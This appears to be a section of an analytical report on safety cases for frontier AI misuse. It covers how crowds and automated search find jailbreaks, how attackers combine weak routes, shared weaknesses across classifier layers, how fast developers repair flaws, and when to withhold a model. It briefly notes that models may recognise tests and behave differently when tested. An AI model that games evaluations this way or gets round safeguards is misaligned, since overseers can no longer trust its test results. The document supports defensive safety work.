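The average time one person takes to find a jailbreak is a poor estimate of how long a crowd will take. Suppose that average is 500 hours and success is largely a matter of luck, equally likely at any moment. The first of ten testers would then succeed after about 50 hours, but the first of 1,000 attackers would need only about half an hour. If that attacker shares the jailbreak, the time needed to find one no longer offers any protection. This is why the hypothetical developer continues testing after release and lets its testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would.

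The example does not cover state agencies, which have far more than $30,000. They already employ experts, so they may gain less from any one answer, but the GTG-1002 campaign showed that they still want AI to do work for them. Anthropic has tried to prepare for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined. It finished the work in October, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours.

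This makes Anthropic's tests of its biology classifiers much more demanding. It also suggests that the effort attackers need could fall abruptly. Once someone can run a similar search with an open-weight model, a novice can draw on skill equal to that of hundreds of bounty hunters, and any estimate of that effort based on hours of human work is out of date.

Testers may also be less capable than the model they test. A grader who doesn't understand an answer may score it as useless when a specialist could act on it, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. The model may also behave differently during a test. Clymer and colleagues dismissed this possibility in 2025 partly because models didn't seem able to deceive testers reliably, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its chapter on misaligned models, lists as a limitation that models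 may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Premise 3: small gains and shared weaknesses

The jailbreak tax is now too small to support this premise by itself, at least for question answering. A stronger fallback model can also undermine the premise without any jailbreak. The best support comes from classifiers that reliably block the dangerous work, or from a model that never learnt how to do it.

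An attacker can combine several routes that each give little help. If a jailbreak, a set of split requests and the fallback model each save 10% of a project's time on different parts of the work, together they save 30%. The developer therefore has to apply its limit to the combination of routes that helps an attacker most, which is much harder to test than each route alone.

Layers of safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose three layers would together miss one harmful request in a thousand if they failed independently, but one harmful request in a hundred has a disguise that fools all three because they are all language models trained on similar examples. Together they then miss at least one in a hundred, and an attacker who finds the disguise can reuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately, to find the weak component, and together, because components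 that work alone can fail in combination. Multiplying the results of separate tests would not reveal those failures.

The size of the gain also depends on the attacker. In the worked example, the guarded system raises a one-month attacker's chance of success by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it raises the two-year attacker's from 5.8% to 10.2%. Such attackers are so rare that a developer who misjudges the risk is unlikely to learn this from experience. Even with no safeguards, the example predicts about 0.4 successful attacks a year, so a developer would have a 30% chance of seeing none in three years and could easily mistake that luck for evidence of good safeguards.

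### Premise 4: finding jailbreaks in time

The repair of Fable 5 is encouraging, since Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It considers a fully robust model "probably impossible" and aims to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do.

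Eighteen days would meet the one-month limit in the example, though the hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Some jailbreaks will take longer to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental ability of the model and have no quick fix, and restricting access may be the only prompt response to them.

Detecting jailbreaks is the greater difficulty. Amazon's researchers reported what they found, but a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and the developer can't start a repair until it knows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also criticise bounty programmes that run for only a month or two and cover a narrow set of attacks. Such programmes give no warning during the rest of the year. Clymer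 and colleagues go further than most companies, proposing that the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

No developer has published enough about its repair times to establish this premise. Establishing it would require two figures for each kind of harm: the delay between a jailbreak's first use and its discovery, and the delay between discovery and repair. Developers could measure the second fairly easily. They could estimate the first by searching stored records for earlier uses of each newly reported jailbreak, as far as their retention rules allow.

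### Premise 5: when the system improves

An ability can change a lot from one model to the next, as it did on AISI's hardened network between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, a Czech report from October 2026, describes an unreleased Anthropic model that found flaws in five widely used platforms and built working exploits from them. For Chrome, it combined four flaws to get past several layers of protection. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and nobody has independently repeated them. But if the results hold up, testing an earlier model's safeguards reveals little about how much an attacker could do by jailbreaking this one.

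Safeguards improve too, as AISI found when it compared two systems' defences against biological misuse. The rising baseline may also keep the capability gain small, although that wouldn't make the world safer.

Premise 5 therefore forecasts that safeguards will keep up, and there isn't enough evidence to say they always will. Clymer and colleagues need less evidence because their case forecasts risk only one month ahead and the developer keeps testing. This is a sensible way to weaken the premise, since it only has to hold until the next test. But that test has to happen before a new model, or a much better set of tools for an old one, reaches users.

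### When developers say they would hold a model back

Companies' frameworks mostly work in two stages. Tests show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and if it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends measures, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

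A model that crosses a threshold triggers stronger measures but can still go on sale, as GPT-6 Astra did. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgement of people who also want to sell the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called its framework outdated and said it was rewriting it. The following month, OpenAI promised to work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

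Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets out numbered claims about misaligned models, as a safety case does. For misuse, the system card for Fable 5.1 relied on premise 3, that the classifiers limit the model's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.8. The risk report also says that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. There may be good reasons for the change, but it makes it harder to check whether a new model would have crossed the old threshold.

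On 30 November 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and moved the start of training for the next from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, and has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic says no incident prompted the training delay.

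### The case for withholding, and the case against

If a developer can't show that its safeguards will keep up with the model's capability, the strongest reason to withhold the model is that it can release the model later but can't reverse a catastrophe. In the worked example, doubling the model's speed-up without improving the safeguards adds 44 expected deaths a month. If two more months of work would restore the old ratio, waiting for that work prevents 88 expected deaths. The delay also gives defenders a head start and testers time to look for routes that nobody has listed. This argument is strongest in biology, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people and society can't repair the weakness quickly.

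Opponents of withholding reply that nobody can prove how future safeguards will perform, so strictly requiring proof would stop every release, including those that help defenders. Anthropic made a related objection in June. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company calling the reported technique a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If one such finding is enough to withdraw a model, and full robustness is impossible, no capable model could stay on sale.

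Withholding also achieves less when a substitute arrives a few months later, and it may give the lead to a less careful company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still supports slowing down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

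A model that a company withholds from release can still cause harm, because someone could steal its weights or employees could misuse it. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, which would at least prevent a company from assuming it has no further duties once it decides not to release a model.

Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced the pause amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, although Amodei calls the delays costly. The rise is weak evidence against the common view that commercial pressure stops companies from withholding models, because one morning's trading proves little about how investors would react to a year-long pause.

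A developer can reasonably be asked for evidence that covers the months until its next test, even though, as the reply about impossible proof says, it can't give a permanent guarantee. If it can't provide that evidence, it has options other than withholding the whole model. It can keep the riskiest cyber abilities for vetted users, as in the three access levels that CNA describes, or block nearly all of biology, as was done when Fable 5 launched. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions another option, strengthening society's defences, for example by protecting critical infrastructure against hacking. In the formula, this lowers the chance that an attacker succeeds or the harm if they do, even when they have a perfect jailbreak.

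Partial restrictions work only if the developer can separate the dangerous ability from the model's other abilities and notice when that separation fails. If an attack could be completed before the problem is fixed, and the model would help attackers far more than any substitute, the developer should keep that ability from the public. A developer that can't do this reliably should withhold the model.
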